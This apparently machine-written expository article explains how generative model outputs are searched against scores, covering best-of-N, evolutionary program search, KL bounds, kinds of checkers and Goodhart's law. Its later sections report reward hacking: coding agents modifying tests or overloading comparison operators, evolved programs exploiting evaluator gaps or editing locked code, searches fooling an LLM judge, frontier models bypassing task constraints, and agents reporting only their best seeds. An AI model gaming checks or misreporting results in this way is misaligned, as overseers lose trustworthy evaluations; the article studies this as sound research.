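# Degrees of verifiability in the objectives used to search generative model outputs

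## Searching a model's outputs against a score

A generative model, such as a large language model that writes text or code, defines a probability distribution over possible outputs, and each run draws one output from it. Two runs on the same prompt can therefore produce two different programs, one correct and one broken. If there is a way to tell better outputs from worse ones, a search can improve the results without retraining the model. The search draws many outputs, scores each, and then keeps the best one or uses it as a starting point for further draws.

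Repeated sampling can greatly increase *coverage*, the share of problems that at least one attempt solves. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) applied it to SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of real issues in software projects. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt each and 56% with 250 attempts.

Coverage is an upper limit on how often the user gets a correct answer, because a person or program still has to select a correct attempt. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) expresses the probability of success as the chance that a correct candidate exists times the chance that the selection picks it if it exists. Coverage can be much higher than the resulting success rate. On MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics, coverage for the small open model Llama-3-8B-Instruct reaches 98%, while a majority vote over the same samples (submitting the most common answer)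 stays near 43%.

A search can only select from what the model produces, and coverage has limits too. On average, 27% of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's attempts at a MATH problem succeed. Ten attempts at each problem would bring coverage to 96% if all the problems were equally hard, but only to 61% at the solve rates Iyengar measured, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

### Best-of-N and resampling

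The simplest search, *best-of-N*, draws N outputs independently, scores them all, and returns the one with the highest score. N is the *search budget*, and the quantity the search maximises is its *objective*. Because the draws are independent, they can all run at once.

*Resampling* needs only a pass/fail check. It draws outputs one at a time until one passes or the budget runs out. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) separates this from ranking because ranking compares candidates with each other, while a verifier accepts or rejects each candidate by itself against a criterion of correctness. Resampling can therefore return nothing, whereas best-of-N always returns a candidate, even when all N are bad. A pass/fail check also gives no reason to prefer one passing output to another.

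### Evolutionary program search

Evolutionary search puts earlier successes back into the prompt, whereas best-of-N draws every sample independently. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) established the method for language models with FunSearch, which combined a frozen model with a scoring function called `evaluate`. Each prompt contained two earlier programs, sorted by score, and asked for the next version. FunSearch ran the new program, discarded it if it crashed, exceeded its limits or gave invalid output, and otherwise stored it with its score. It divided the stored programs into separate "islands" that evolved independently. From time to time, it wiped the worse half of the islands and restarted each from a good program on a surviving island.

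FunSearch used about a million samples to produce its results. The best known is a cap set of 512 vectors in eight dimensions, larger than any known before. A cap set is a set of vectors with entries 0, 1 and 2 in which no three vectors sum to zero modulo 3. The set was hard to find, but a computer can easily check all of its roughly 22 million triples.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, is the successor. FunSearch evolved one function of up to 10 or 20 lines; AlphaEvolve evolves whole files of up to hundreds of lines, and needs thousands of model samples where FunSearch used millions. It has a generator (the language model), an evaluator (usually the user's own code) and a population of programs with their scores. The loop runs as follows in the account that Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) give in *AlphaEvolve*:

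1. The user supplies a working initial program, marks the blocks that may change, and writes an evaluation function that returns one or more numbers, higher being better.
2. The controller draws a parent program from the population, plus some others as inspiration.
3. It builds a prompt from these programs, their scores and any background that the user has provided.
4. The language model replies with an edit: passages to find in the parent, and text to put in their place.
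5. The controller applies the edit, which gives a child program.
6. The evaluator runs the child and scores it. Users can set easy tests to run first, so that weak children drop out before the expensive ones.
7. The child and its scores enter the population, and the loop returns to step 2.

The user alone sets the objective. According to Google Cloud's customer documentation, *Overview of AlphaEvolve*, users provide functionally correct starting code and choose the evaluation metrics.

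Since the weights never change, any improvement from one round to the next has to come through the prompt. *DeltaEvolve* (Jiang, Ding and Zhu, 2026) tested which part of the feedback matters most. Hiding the scores from the model while still filling the prompt with top-scoring programs barely changed the result on a black-box optimisation task, from 2.642 to 2.578. Showing the scores but picking the earlier programs at random lowered it to 1.429. Four other tasks showed the same pattern. The evaluator therefore affects the search mainly by determining which programs the model sees next. Its mistakes do more harm than in best-of-N, because a program that scores well through a fault in the evaluator can become a parent of later programs.

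The number of model calls can also greatly understate the amount of searching. In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) ran AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems, mostly in a mode where each evolved program is itself a search procedure. The evaluator gives the program a fixed time, say 100 seconds, and scores the best object it finds. One slow call to the language model can thus start a search that takes little compute and tests millions of constructions against the same scoring function. Some of the resulting programs exploited loopholes in that function, as discussed in the section on computed scores.

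### How hard a search selects

For best-of-N there is a standard measure of selection pressure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the outputs that the search returns and the outputs that the model would have given unaided. To compute it, take each returned output, divide its probability under the search by its probability under the model alone, take the logarithm, and average. If the selection changes nothing, the result is zero. With natural logarithms the unit is the *nat*. The usual formula is

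KL = log N − (N−1)/N.

The formula follows from the ranks of the outputs. Give each output a rank u, the fraction of the model's draws that score below it. For a single draw, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of N draws has a rank below u only if all N do, which happens with probability u^N, so the winner's rank has density N·u^(N−1). Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, state equivalently that best-of-N multiplies each output's original probability density by N·u^(N−1). An output at the very top becomes N times as likely, and a mediocre one becomes very unlikely when N is large. The average logarithm of this multiplier among winners is log N plus (N−1) times the average of log u. Since log u averages −1/N among winners, the result is log N − (N−1)/N.

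For N = 100, log N is 4.605 and (N−1)/N is 0.99, so the KL is about 3.6 nats. Ten draws give 1.4 nats and a thousand give 5.9. Because the KL grows logarithmically, reaching 10 nats takes around 60,000 draws, according to OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*.

The formula is exact if the outputs form a continuum and no two of them tie on the score. For discrete outputs such as text, it is only an upper bound. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved this in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, correcting earlier papers that had treated the formula as an equality. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. At best, the search always returns the good one, so the true KL never exceeds log 2, about 0.7 nats, for any N, while the formula gives 3.6 nats at N = 100.

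How much this matters depends on how often the model produces the same output more than once. Beirami and colleagues bound the error by 2N(N−1)δ, where δ is the probability of the model's most likely output. If no output is likelier than one in a million, the error at N = 100 is at most 0.02 nats. Long programs will often meet that condition, but one-word answers will not.

A pass/fail check produces many ties, which makes the formula unsuitable. OpenAI gives the KL for the first draw in a set of acceptable outputs as minus the logarithm of that set's probability under the model. If one output in a hundred passes, resampling until one passes gives a KL of 4.6 nats, and raising the cap on the number of draws cannot raise it above that.

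These figures don't measure whether the score is a good one. A score that measures the wrong thing gives the same 3.6 nats at N = 100 as a perfect one. Best-of-100 also beats a fresh single draw about 99% of the time (N/(N+1), in the continuous case that Gui and colleagues analyse), but this win rate is measured with the same score used for selection. The formula assumes independent draws from one distribution, so it does not apply to AlphaEvolve, where each prompt depends on earlier scores.

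### Intent, stated property and check

Suppose a user wants a program that sorts the day's order numbers into ascending order every night, keeps all of them, and may take a minute to finish. This is the *intent*, what the user wants the output to be or do, whether or not anyone has written it down. The user then writes a requirement, the *stated property*: "for every list of whole numbers, the program returns a list in ascending order." Nobody can run a program on every list, so the user writes a *check*, a procedure that returns a verdict on each candidate. This check runs the program on twenty lists of at most ten numbers, allows one second for each, and passes the program if every result is in ascending order.

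A search that draws many candidate programs and runs this check on them might turn up the following four.

| Candidate program | Verdict of the check | Has the stated property | Serves the intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorts any list correctly and fast | Pass | Yes | Yes |
| Always returns an empty list | Pass | Yes | No |
| Sorts the first ten numbers, leaves the rest alone | Pass | No | No |
| Sorts correctly, but needs two seconds to start | Fail | Yes | Yes |

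The program that returns an empty list fully satisfies the stated requirement, because an empty list is in ascending order. The user forgot to write that the result must contain the same numbers as the input. This difference between the intent and the stated property is the *specification gap*. More testing against the written requirement will not close it, and even a mathematical proof would only show that the program meets that requirement.

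The program that sorts only ten numbers passes for a different reason: the requirement covers long lists, but the check doesn't include any. The *checking gap* is the difference between the stated property and the verdict of the check as run, and adding tests does narrow it. Both programs are *accepted errors*, which are outputs that pass the check but lack the stated property or defeat the intent. The program that starts slowly is a *false rejection*, because it has the stated property but fails a time limit that was in the check and not in the requirement.

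On real problems, closing the specification gap can take far longer than adding one forgotten clause. Georgiev and colleagues report that setting up a problem in AlphaEvolve usually took up to a few hours. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with the system, describes subject experts who spent many months discovering hidden constraints they had to add before the search moved toward valid solutions. The two reports are compatible because writing an evaluator that runs is quick, but missing requirements often show up only after the search returns something that violates them.

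An objective may come from an exact checker, a computed approximation, a partial test suite or a learned scorer. The sections on these four kinds mainly cover the checking gap. A separate section then covers the specification gap, which can occur with any of the four.

### What wrong verdicts do to a search

The effect of the checking gap on resampling can be worked out exactly. Let p be the share of draws that have the stated property, τ the share of those that pass, and f the share of wrong draws that pass. A single draw passes with probability s = τp + f(1−p). Iyengar shows that, for independent draws on one task, the chance of ending with a right output within N draws is

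(τp/s) × (1 − (1−s)^N).

Increasing N raises the right-hand factor, the chance that at least one output passes, toward 1. It does not change the left-hand factor, which is the share of passing outputs that are correct.

Suppose one in ten of a model's sorting programs is correct, and a check passes every correct program and 5% of the incorrect ones. Of 1,000 programs, 100 correct ones and 45 incorrect ones pass. If the search accepts the first program that passes, the chance of accepting a correct one within ten draws is about 55%. Within a hundred draws it reaches 69% (100 out of 145), and further draws don't raise it, even though a hundred draws almost certainly include a correct program. Stroebl and colleagues likewise argue that, with unit tests, more resampling cannot reduce the probability that an accepted solution is wrong.

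They regard false rejections as less of a problem, since one can draw again. This is true when the check never accepts a wrong output. If the sorting check rejected every wrong program and half of the right ones, the average number of draws to a pass would double from ten to twenty, but every accepted program would still be right. With a check that still accepts 5% of wrong programs, rejecting half of the right ones leaves 50 right programs and 45 wrong ones among those that pass, and the ceiling drops from 69% to 53%.

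## Four kinds of objective and how to tell them apart

The 69% ceiling for the sorting programs came from the 5% of wrong programs that pass the check. The causes of that 5%, and the ways to lower it, depend on how the check decides what to accept. There are four kinds of check, which differ in how the outputs they accept relate to the outputs that have the stated property. A numerical objective becomes a check when it is given a cut-off, such as "accept any score above 0.9".

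- An *exact checker* accepts an output only if it has the stated property. Suppose the property is "two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051". A program that multiplies the two proposed numbers and compares the result with 8,051 is an exact checker.
- A *computed approximation* is a fixed formula, simulation or measurement that estimates the stated property with some error. A simulation of how far a bridge sags under load may pass a bridge that sags too far and fail one that doesn't.
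- A *partial test suite* is a set of checks that every correct output should pass, but that some incorrect outputs also pass. The twenty lists in the sorting example are one.
- A *learned scorer* is a trained model that predicts quality. It may be a *reward model*, which learns from people's choices between outputs, or a general language model with instructions to act as a judge.

An exact checker never accepts a wrong output, but it can reject correct ones. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, grade attempts at 68 open mathematical problems with Lean, software that checks every step of a formal proof. They regard an accepted proof as definitive, but warn that a model may find a correct argument and get no credit because it fails to write the argument in Lean.

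### The questions that separate them

| | Exact checker | Computed approximation | Partial test suite | Learned scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a pass imply the stated property? | Yes | No | No | No |
| Which way can it err? | Rejects right outputs | Both ways | Accepts wrong outputs | Both ways |
| Is it fixed in advance or learned from data? | Fixed | Fixed, sometimes with a few fitted numbers | Fixed | Learned |
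| Can a person read it and find the error? | Usually | Often, term by term | Often, by looking for untested cases | Rarely |
| Does the same output always get the same score? | Usually | Only under fixed conditions | Usually | Often not |

The first three questions are enough to assign a class. If a pass implies the stated property, the check is exact, even if it is a neural network. *Spec2Weights* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) studies small networks whose weights a language model wrote directly from a plain-language specification, without training. One of these networks decides whether a filled Sudoku grid is valid, and the paper proves it correct for all 9^81 filled grids. If a pass doesn't imply the property and a trained model gives the verdict, the check is a learned scorer. Of the remaining checks, those that can only err by accepting wrong outputs are partial test suites,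 and those that can also reject correct ones are computed approximations.

Data can help to choose a fixed formula, so using data doesn't by itself make an objective learned. As a practical test, an objective counts as fixed if a person could follow a written rule by hand and reach the same verdict. *AutoPyVerifier* (2026) presents a system that learns its checks from data, but the checks are compact Python functions. A person can read such a function, notice that it checks only the format of an answer, and correct it, so it belongs with the fixed checks once the learning is over. A rubric applied by a language model counts as learned, even though the rubric is a written rule, because the model's weights determine whether an answer meets it and nobody could work out the verdict by reading the rubric.

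The last two questions describe tendencies, and repeatability varies a lot within a class. The judge in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) always picks the most likely next word and runs on fixed hardware and software, which makes its output "(almost) deterministic". In *Even with AI, Bijection Discovery is Still Hard*, Brown, He and colleagues (2025) found that another judge gave scores across the entire possible range when it scored the same program repeatedly. Inconsistent scoring matters in a search because each new mediocre output is another chance to get a high score by luck.

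### One docking program, two classes

*Docking* programs, which chemists use to look for drugs, predict how a small molecule would sit in a pocket of a protein and how tightly it would bind. *AutoDock Vina* (Trott and Olson, 2010) gives the formula behind one well-known program. The formula adds up contributions from pairs of atoms based on the distance between them, with a penalty for overlap and bonuses for good contact, hydrogen bonds and contact between water-repelling groups. It then divides the total by a factor that grows with the number of rotatable bonds in the molecule. The result is an energy in kilocalories per mole (kcal/mol), and a lower value means tighter binding. Vina tries many positions and shapes of the molecule, called *poses*, and reports the best ones it finds.

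Running Vina is an exact check of the property "scores below −10 in Vina, with this protein structure, these settings and this random seed". Trott and Olson ran it with the same seed on one processor core and on eight, and got identical results. The seed varies by default, so repeated runs can give different poses, as *1001 Ways to run AutoDock Vina for virtual screening* explains. A run that passes still proves that some pose scores below −10, because it has found one. A run that fails doesn't rule this out, since the search may have missed such a pose.

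The same program is a computed approximation of the property "binds the protein". Across 190 complexes of known structure, Vina's predicted binding energies had a standard error of 2.85 kcal/mol, which corresponds to roughly a hundredfold difference in binding strength at room temperature.

Docking scores rank some molecules too high and others too low. *Molecular Dynamics-Guided Triage of Approved Drugs Against Escherichia coli Resistance Targets* reports that scores tracked molecular size at every target. The same few large drugs topped the lists for unrelated targets, while trimethoprim, a small antibiotic that does bind its target, ranked in the middle. In *Modeling the expansion of virtual screening libraries*, Lyu, Irwin and Shoichet (2023) found molecules that score far too well. When they docked 1.3 billion molecules against one receptor with another program, DOCK, over 98% of the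 top 100 were in the wrong *tautomer*, meaning that a hydrogen atom was in the wrong place. They distinguish these rare exploits, which concentrate at the top of the list, from ordinary scoring errors, which are spread throughout it. The score is still informative despite both problems, since when chemists tested about 500 molecules for each of two receptors, those with better scores bound more often.

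We therefore can't say whether a docking program is an exact checker until we specify the property being checked. The same is true of other checks, and any check is exact if the property merely describes the check's output.

| Check | Exact for | Not exact for | Class in that case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests on every pair of 8-bit numbers | "Right for all 8-bit pairs" | "Right for all whole numbers" | Partial test suite |
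| Floating-point test of a > b | "The computed a exceeds the computed b" | "a > b" | Computed approximation |
| Docking score | "Scores below −10 with this seed" | "Binds the protein" | Computed approximation |
| Match with a known final answer | "The final answer is the reference answer" | "The solution is correct" | Partial test suite |
| Rubric applied by a language model | "This judge gave it 8 out of 10 in this run" | "Meets the rubric" | Learned scorer |
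| Timed benchmark | "This run took under a second" | "The program normally takes under a second" | Computed approximation |

### Hard cases

A test suite that covers every possible input is exact. *Fuzzing with Fast Failure Feedback* (2020) credits Goodenough and colleagues with observing that exhaustive testing can serve as a proof. One of the networks that Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined performs five operations on pairs of 8-bit numbers. It therefore has 5 × 256 × 256 = 327,680 possible inputs, and testing them all took 4.5 seconds.

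Such a test is a proof only if the network also gives the same answers every time it runs. Different hardware may add the same numbers in a different order, and rounding can then change the sum. Bhattacharjee and colleagues rule this out by showing that the sums inside the network stay below 2^24 in units of the smallest step. In that range, 32-bit floating-point arithmetic represents every whole number exactly, so there is no rounding. The guarantee doesn't hold if the hardware uses a lower-precision mode. It also doesn't cover inputs outside the tested domain, and often there is no warning when an input falls outside it. For example, their network for shortest paths is exact up to a distance of 4,096 and returns 4,096 for anything longer.

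Few domains are small enough to test exhaustively. A function of one 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion possible inputs, and a computer can test them all. A function of two 32-bit numbers, or one 64-bit number, has about 1.8 × 10^19, which *Accuracy of Mathematical Functions in Julia* (2025) considers generally too many to test exhaustively. The sorting requirement covers lists of any length, so no finite number of lists would make that suite exact.

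A floating-point test of an inequality can go wrong because computers store most decimal fractions with a rounding error. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, the test 0.1 + 0.2 > 0.3 comes out true. *Interval arithmetic* solves this by replacing each number with a lower and an upper bound, and rounding the lower bound down and the upper bound up at every step (*outward rounding*). The test accepts the inequality only if it holds for the whole interval. This makes the test exact, although it may reject a true inequality when the two sides are very close. *An exact hierarchy for Lebesgue's universal covering constant* (2026) relies on such a verifier for a lower bound of 0.834 in a geometric problem. The verifier recomputes every local bound and ignores any value stored with the certificate.

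Adding a safety margin takes less work. The checker in *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) allows no overlap between circles and shrinks them slightly to remove artefacts of numerical precision. If the margin is larger than the rounding error, every packing that passes is valid.

A search can use the fast approximate test throughout and the exact one only at the end. According to *A Proof of the Most Informative Boolean Function Conjecture* (2026), floating-point results may guide the search but can't justify accepting anything. Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026) took this approach in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*. They lowered the bound on the exponent, which describes how the number of operations needed to multiply large matrices grows with their size, from 2.371339 to 2.371177. They optimised about seven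 million parameters numerically and then certified the result rigorously. One quantity in the constraint has no closed formula, so they replaced it with an upper bound that can only make the constraint harder to satisfy. The substitution may reduce the improvement, but it can't produce a false bound on the exponent.

Matching an output to a known final answer can fail even when the output is correct. For example, plain text comparison rejects "1/2" if the answer key has "0.5". Software that compares mathematical expressions avoids that mistake, but *CompassVerifier* (2025) notes that answer-checking methods still often fail to match answers because models phrase their outputs unpredictably. A match is also only evidence that the solution is correct, since faulty reasoning can reach the right number.

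In a timed benchmark, other work on the machine can slow a program down, and data left in memory from an earlier run can speed it up. Repeating the run and taking the median reduces this noise, but it doesn't show that the program takes under a second on every input, because the benchmark still times only some inputs.

### Why the four kinds do not form a ladder

*Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026) ranks verification schemes on one scale by where the specification comes from and what a pass guarantees. A model's own assurance that its answer is right sits at L0, fixed rules derived from the problem at L1, independent ground truth at L2, and formal systems that can decide a property at L3 and L4. L5, complete verification of arbitrary properties, is impossible. The scale is reasonable as a ranking of guarantees, and Yin is right that more sampling can't turn a check of some candidates into a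 proof that none is missing.

Someone running a search also needs to know a check's error rate, not just what it guarantees. Suppose again that 100 of 1,000 sorting programs are correct. A thin test suite, with a single short list, might pass all 100 correct programs and 180 of the 900 wrong ones. A learned judge that reads the code might pass 90 correct programs and 27 wrong ones. Resampling can then reach at most 36% correct with the suite and 77% with the judge. Neither check guarantees that a program is correct, but the judge errs less often. Better tests could reverse the order. If the suite passed only nine wrong programs, its ceiling would be 92%. These figures are invented, but they are consistent with the definitions.

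Yin's scale ranks some learned checks above fixed ones. It places DiVERSE, a trained model that checks reasoning step by step, at L2 because its training labels came from known answers. It places fixed rules derived from the problem one level lower.

Whether a computed or a learned score works better can depend on the task. *Co-folding* models are learned models that predict the joint structure of a protein and a molecule. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* found that they reproduced structures and binding strengths well enough to raise hopes that they could also pick out the false positives in docking results. But when tested on molecules from three large docking screens, they re-ranked the lists unreliably.

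### Objectives that mix the kinds

A real objective may not fit one class, but its parts can be classified separately. Adamczewski and Bloom describe HorizonMath, a benchmark of unsolved problems that accepts a proposed formula if its value matches a high-precision reference number and a language-model judge finds that it doesn't hard-code that number. The judge is a learned scorer. The numerical match is a partial test suite for "equals the constant", because a correct formula always matches but a wrong one may also match by coincidence.

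Some checks have features of more than one kind. Vina's formula contains six weights that Trott and Olson tuned on measured complexes, and they see their approach as closer to machine learning than to physics. It counts as a computed approximation because a person can follow the formula by hand and see which term produced a good score. But its weights may work badly for kinds of molecules that were rare in the tuning data, which is a typical fault of learned scorers.

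Where the parts can be separated, the guarantee depends on how the objective combines them. If an output must pass every part, a pass still implies whatever the exact parts imply. In *Verifier-guided discovery of exact high-order mimetic operators with large language models*, De Curtò and de Zarzà (2026) searched in this way for numerical schemes that solve differential equations. A language model proposed the structure of a scheme, a deterministic program computed the coefficients, and a verifier rejected any candidate that failed even one required identity, however good its other results. For four leading candidates, they then rebuilt the coefficients as exact fractions, which made the check of the identities exact. They also tested the schemes for spurious solutions on ten grid sizes, from 40 cells to 640, which is a partial test suite for the property "no spurious solutions on any grid".

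Averaging an exact score with an inexact one can lose the guarantee that the exact score provides. Brown and colleagues searched for programs that compute a *bijection*, a rule that pairs every object in one set with exactly one in another, for every size n. They ran each program on all objects of one small size and averaged three numbers: the share of target objects it reached, the share of its results that were distinct, and the share that belonged to the target set. A perfect average shows that the program computes a bijection at that size, but only partly tests whether it does so at every size. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) stresses that mathematicians using AlphaEvolve must still get from a finite test set to a general statement themselves. Brown and colleagues then averaged the test score with scores from a language-model judge, which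 checked for cheating and rewarded simplicity.

In one of their problems, with 14 objects on each side, the best program reached 13 of the targets, for an average of 0.95 on the three computed numbers. Suppose the judge's score makes up a fifth of the total, and the judge gives this program 1.0 and a true bijection 0.5. The program then scores 0.96 and the bijection 0.90, although the computed numbers alone would have ranked the bijection higher.

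Brown and colleagues had trouble choosing the judge's weight. When it was too low, the objective didn't penalise pathological programs enough, and when it was too high, the judge's random high scores misled the search. They suggest using language models to filter out cheating programs instead of including them in the score. A perfect score would then prove that the program gives a bijection at the tested size, even if the judge were erratic.

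## Regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial failure in a search

A check can work well on a model's ordinary outputs and still be wrong about the output a search returns, because the search chose that output for its high score. This is a case of *Goodhart's law*. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about British monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. A later and better-known wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

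*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms behind the law, all of which Garrabrant had proposed earlier. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of the work, *New paper*, uses V for the true goal and U for the measure, and takes its examples from basketball. In a search, V is how well an output serves the user's intent, and U is its score.

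- *Regressional*: the score is quality plus some error, so picking the highest score also picks a large error. Height helps in basketball, but a random person seven feet tall is probably worse than the best player, who may be much shorter.
- *Extremal*: the score tracks quality among ordinary outputs, but not among the extreme ones that only a strong search reaches. The tallest man on record, at 8'11", needed leg braces to walk.
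- *Causal*: something raises the score without raising the quality that normally goes with it. Tall people tend to be better at basketball, but practising basketball won't make anyone taller.
- *Adversarial*: someone with a different goal knows the score and arranges to do well on it. Hopeful players lie about their height.

### Why the winner's score is too high

We can work out the regressional mechanism exactly in a simple model. Let U = V + E, where U is the score, V is the quality of the output and E is the error of the score. Suppose that V and E are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and variances σ² and τ² respectively. We want to find the average quality of outputs with a given score u.

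Look for a number b that makes V − bU uncorrelated with U. The covariance of V with U is σ², because E is independent of V, and the variance of U is σ² + τ². The covariance of V − bU with U is therefore σ² − b(σ² + τ²), which is zero when b = σ²/(σ² + τ²). Jointly Gaussian variables that are uncorrelated are also independent, so knowing the score gives no information about V − bU, and its average stays at zero. Hence

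E[V | U = u] = u × σ²/(σ² + τ²).

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) proves this formula and shows that it holds approximately for errors with other distributions if V is Gaussian and the errors are small and bounded.

If quality and error both have variance 1, the expected quality is half the score. The best of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 2.51. The scores have a standard deviation of √2, so the winning score in a best-of-100 search averages about 3.55. On average, half of that, about 1.77, is quality and the rest is error. With a score without error, the same 100 draws would have given an average quality of 2.51, and 16 draws would have been enough to reach 1.77.

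Adding noise to the score raises the winner's average score but lowers its average true quality. If the error's variance is 9, the winner's score averages 7.93 and its true quality 0.79. Users therefore can't compare two evaluators by their winners' scores.

True quality still rises with the search budget. Gao and colleagues point out that if regressional failure were the only mechanism, quality would always rise with the score. Cost would then be the only reason to stop searching. But when errors are heavy-tailed, quality may not rise with the score, as the section on learned scorers explains.

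Scoring the winner again removes the bias if the second score's error is independent of the first's, since the second score will then average 1.77. Halving all the scores would also give unbiased estimates in this example, but it wouldn't change which output wins. Such a correction changes the winner only if some scores are more reliable than others. Suppose one program scores 3.0 on a few tests, with an error variance of 1, and another scores 2.4 on many tests, with an error variance of 0.25. The formula gives expected qualities of 1.5 and 1.92, so the second program is the better choice.

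*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (Akhbari, 2026) uses the term "overfitting tax" for the loss from selecting with an imperfect score. The more candidates a search ranks, the more likely the top score is too high. In the example with equal variances, a single draw has a positive error half the time, while the winner of 100 draws has one about 99% of the time. In an evolutionary search, the effect depends on the total number of candidates evaluated, so spreading a budget over more generations need not reduce it.

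Akhbari also describes agents that privately ran one method with many random seeds and shared only the best result. This is a search over E alone, so it does not improve the method. If each run has an error variance of 1, the best of 100 runs overstates the method's quality by 2.51 on average.

### Failures that only a strong search finds

Extremal failure can make a larger search return worse outputs. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two ways in which the relation between measure and goal can break down at the extremes. In *model insufficiency*, a simple formula fitted to ordinary cases leaves out terms that become large elsewhere. In a *change in regime*, the relation itself is different in the extreme region. For example, a wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds what it was built for. More data from ordinary cases can help with model insufficiency by revealing a small term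 that the formula left out, but it can't reveal a change in regime, however accurately the formula fits those cases.

A rare exploit is a simple example in a search. In the Gaussian model with equal variances, suppose that one output in 1,000 scores 10 although its quality is 0, no better than an average draw. Almost no ordinary output scores that high, so the search selects the exploit whenever it appears.

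| Search budget N | Winning score without exploits | Quality of the winner without exploits | Chance that an exploit appears | Quality of the winner with exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1% | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1% | 1.08 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 10% | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 63% | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | over 99.9% | 0.00 |

When exploits are present, quality peaks at a budget somewhat above 100 and then falls to that of a single random draw. Testing the score beforehand may not reveal this problem, because someone who compares it with careful human judgement on 100 outputs has a 90% chance of seeing no exploit. They will then conclude that higher scores mean better outputs, which is correct for a search with a budget of 10 but badly wrong for one with a budget of 10,000.

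The rare wrong tautomers that filled the top of the docking list follow this pattern.

Gao and colleagues found a rise and fall of this kind with learned scorers. They used a large reward model in place of human judgement and searched with smaller reward models trained on its labels. As the search grew stronger, the large model's score for the selected outputs first rose and then fell. The regressional formula can't produce a fall, so either the errors violated its assumptions or another mechanism caused it. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal failure, because a stronger search returns outputs less like those the small models were trained on. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, gives a similar account of training, in which high scores correlate with real quality at first, but superficial features come to dominate the score on unfamiliar outputs.

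### Changing the score without the quality

Causal failure requires an intervention. Manheim and Garrabrant's clearest case is *metric manipulation*, such as a teacher changing pupils' grades. The pupils learn nothing from the change, and their grades no longer show what they have learned.

Programs can do the same to their tests, and a broken program can then get the same score as a working one. In *The Memory Trap* (2026), a classifier sorted 5,980 sessions in which coding agents had cheated on tests. Its categories include modifying the tests and overloading comparison operators (redefining "equals" so that a wrong result counts as a match). An AlphaEvolve user quoted in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* saw a program create a new kind of list in which "length" had a different meaning.

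Best-of-N only selects among finished outputs, but it can still fail this way when those outputs are programs, because a program can intervene in the evaluation when the evaluator runs it. Short text answers scored by a fixed formula can't do this. Running each program in a separate process, without access to the tests or the comparison code, keeps programs from intervening.

### Blind and informed search

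In Manheim and Garrabrant's adversarial class, a user selects by a measure, and an agent wants something else. In one of their models, the score is again quality plus an error. The agent knows this and favours outputs that have both a large error and the property it wants. When the user picks the outputs with the highest scores, they get large errors and the agent's property along with them.

It is less clear who the adversary is when the scorer is fixed. A formula, a test suite or a frozen model has no goals and doesn't react to the search. The adversary could instead be the language model that generates the outputs, or someone who can influence it, for instance by placing text in its training data. Gao and colleagues didn't expect adversarial effects in their 2022 experiments because their models weren't capable enough to carry out adversarial strategies. Newer models may be capable enough.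 Akhbari cites 103 cases, catalogued by the AI evaluation organisation METR, in which frontier models bypassed or ignored a task's constraints without being prompted to.

A search can fail in the same way whether or not the model has goals of its own, which is hard to establish. The outcome depends on how often the generator produces exploits, and on whether that frequency changes when the generator has information about the check. In a *blind search*, the generator has no such information, and exploits reach the top of the ranking through selection alone. In an *informed search*, the generator can read the check, or infer it from scores, and target its weak points.

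*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) reports two exploits that can be explained without assuming any intent. The search evolved programs that decide which entries to keep in a language model's *KV cache*, its stored record of the text so far, when memory is short. The evaluator accepted each program's list of entries to keep without checking that its length matched the memory budget. A program that keeps too many entries loses less information, which gives it an unfair advantage. The search found a program that exploited this omission by doing nothing.

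In the second case, the search altered code that was supposed to stay locked. The default prompt included a request for improvements but didn't mention the lock, and the search software didn't enforce it. One line of descent left the locked code intact, but only by accident. The model could have made all these edits without any information that they broke a rule.

A search can also exploit the model that judges its results instead of meeting its intended goal. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes Rainbow Teaming, a search for prompts that would get a language model to give unsafe answers, which instead found prompts that exploited the judge. *AI Finds A Way* also notes that different optimisation methods have found closely related exploits, which suggests that the exploits depend more on the flaw in the score than on the search method.

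An informed search may only need to open a file to exploit its objective. *Chasing the Public Score* (2026) asked coding agents to build a classifier from 600 training examples. The agents could also read the labels of 200 public evaluation examples, while another 200 examples stayed hidden. A run counted as exploitative if the agent's code used the public labels as a shortcut to a better public score, instead of improving the classifier in a way that carries over to the hidden examples.

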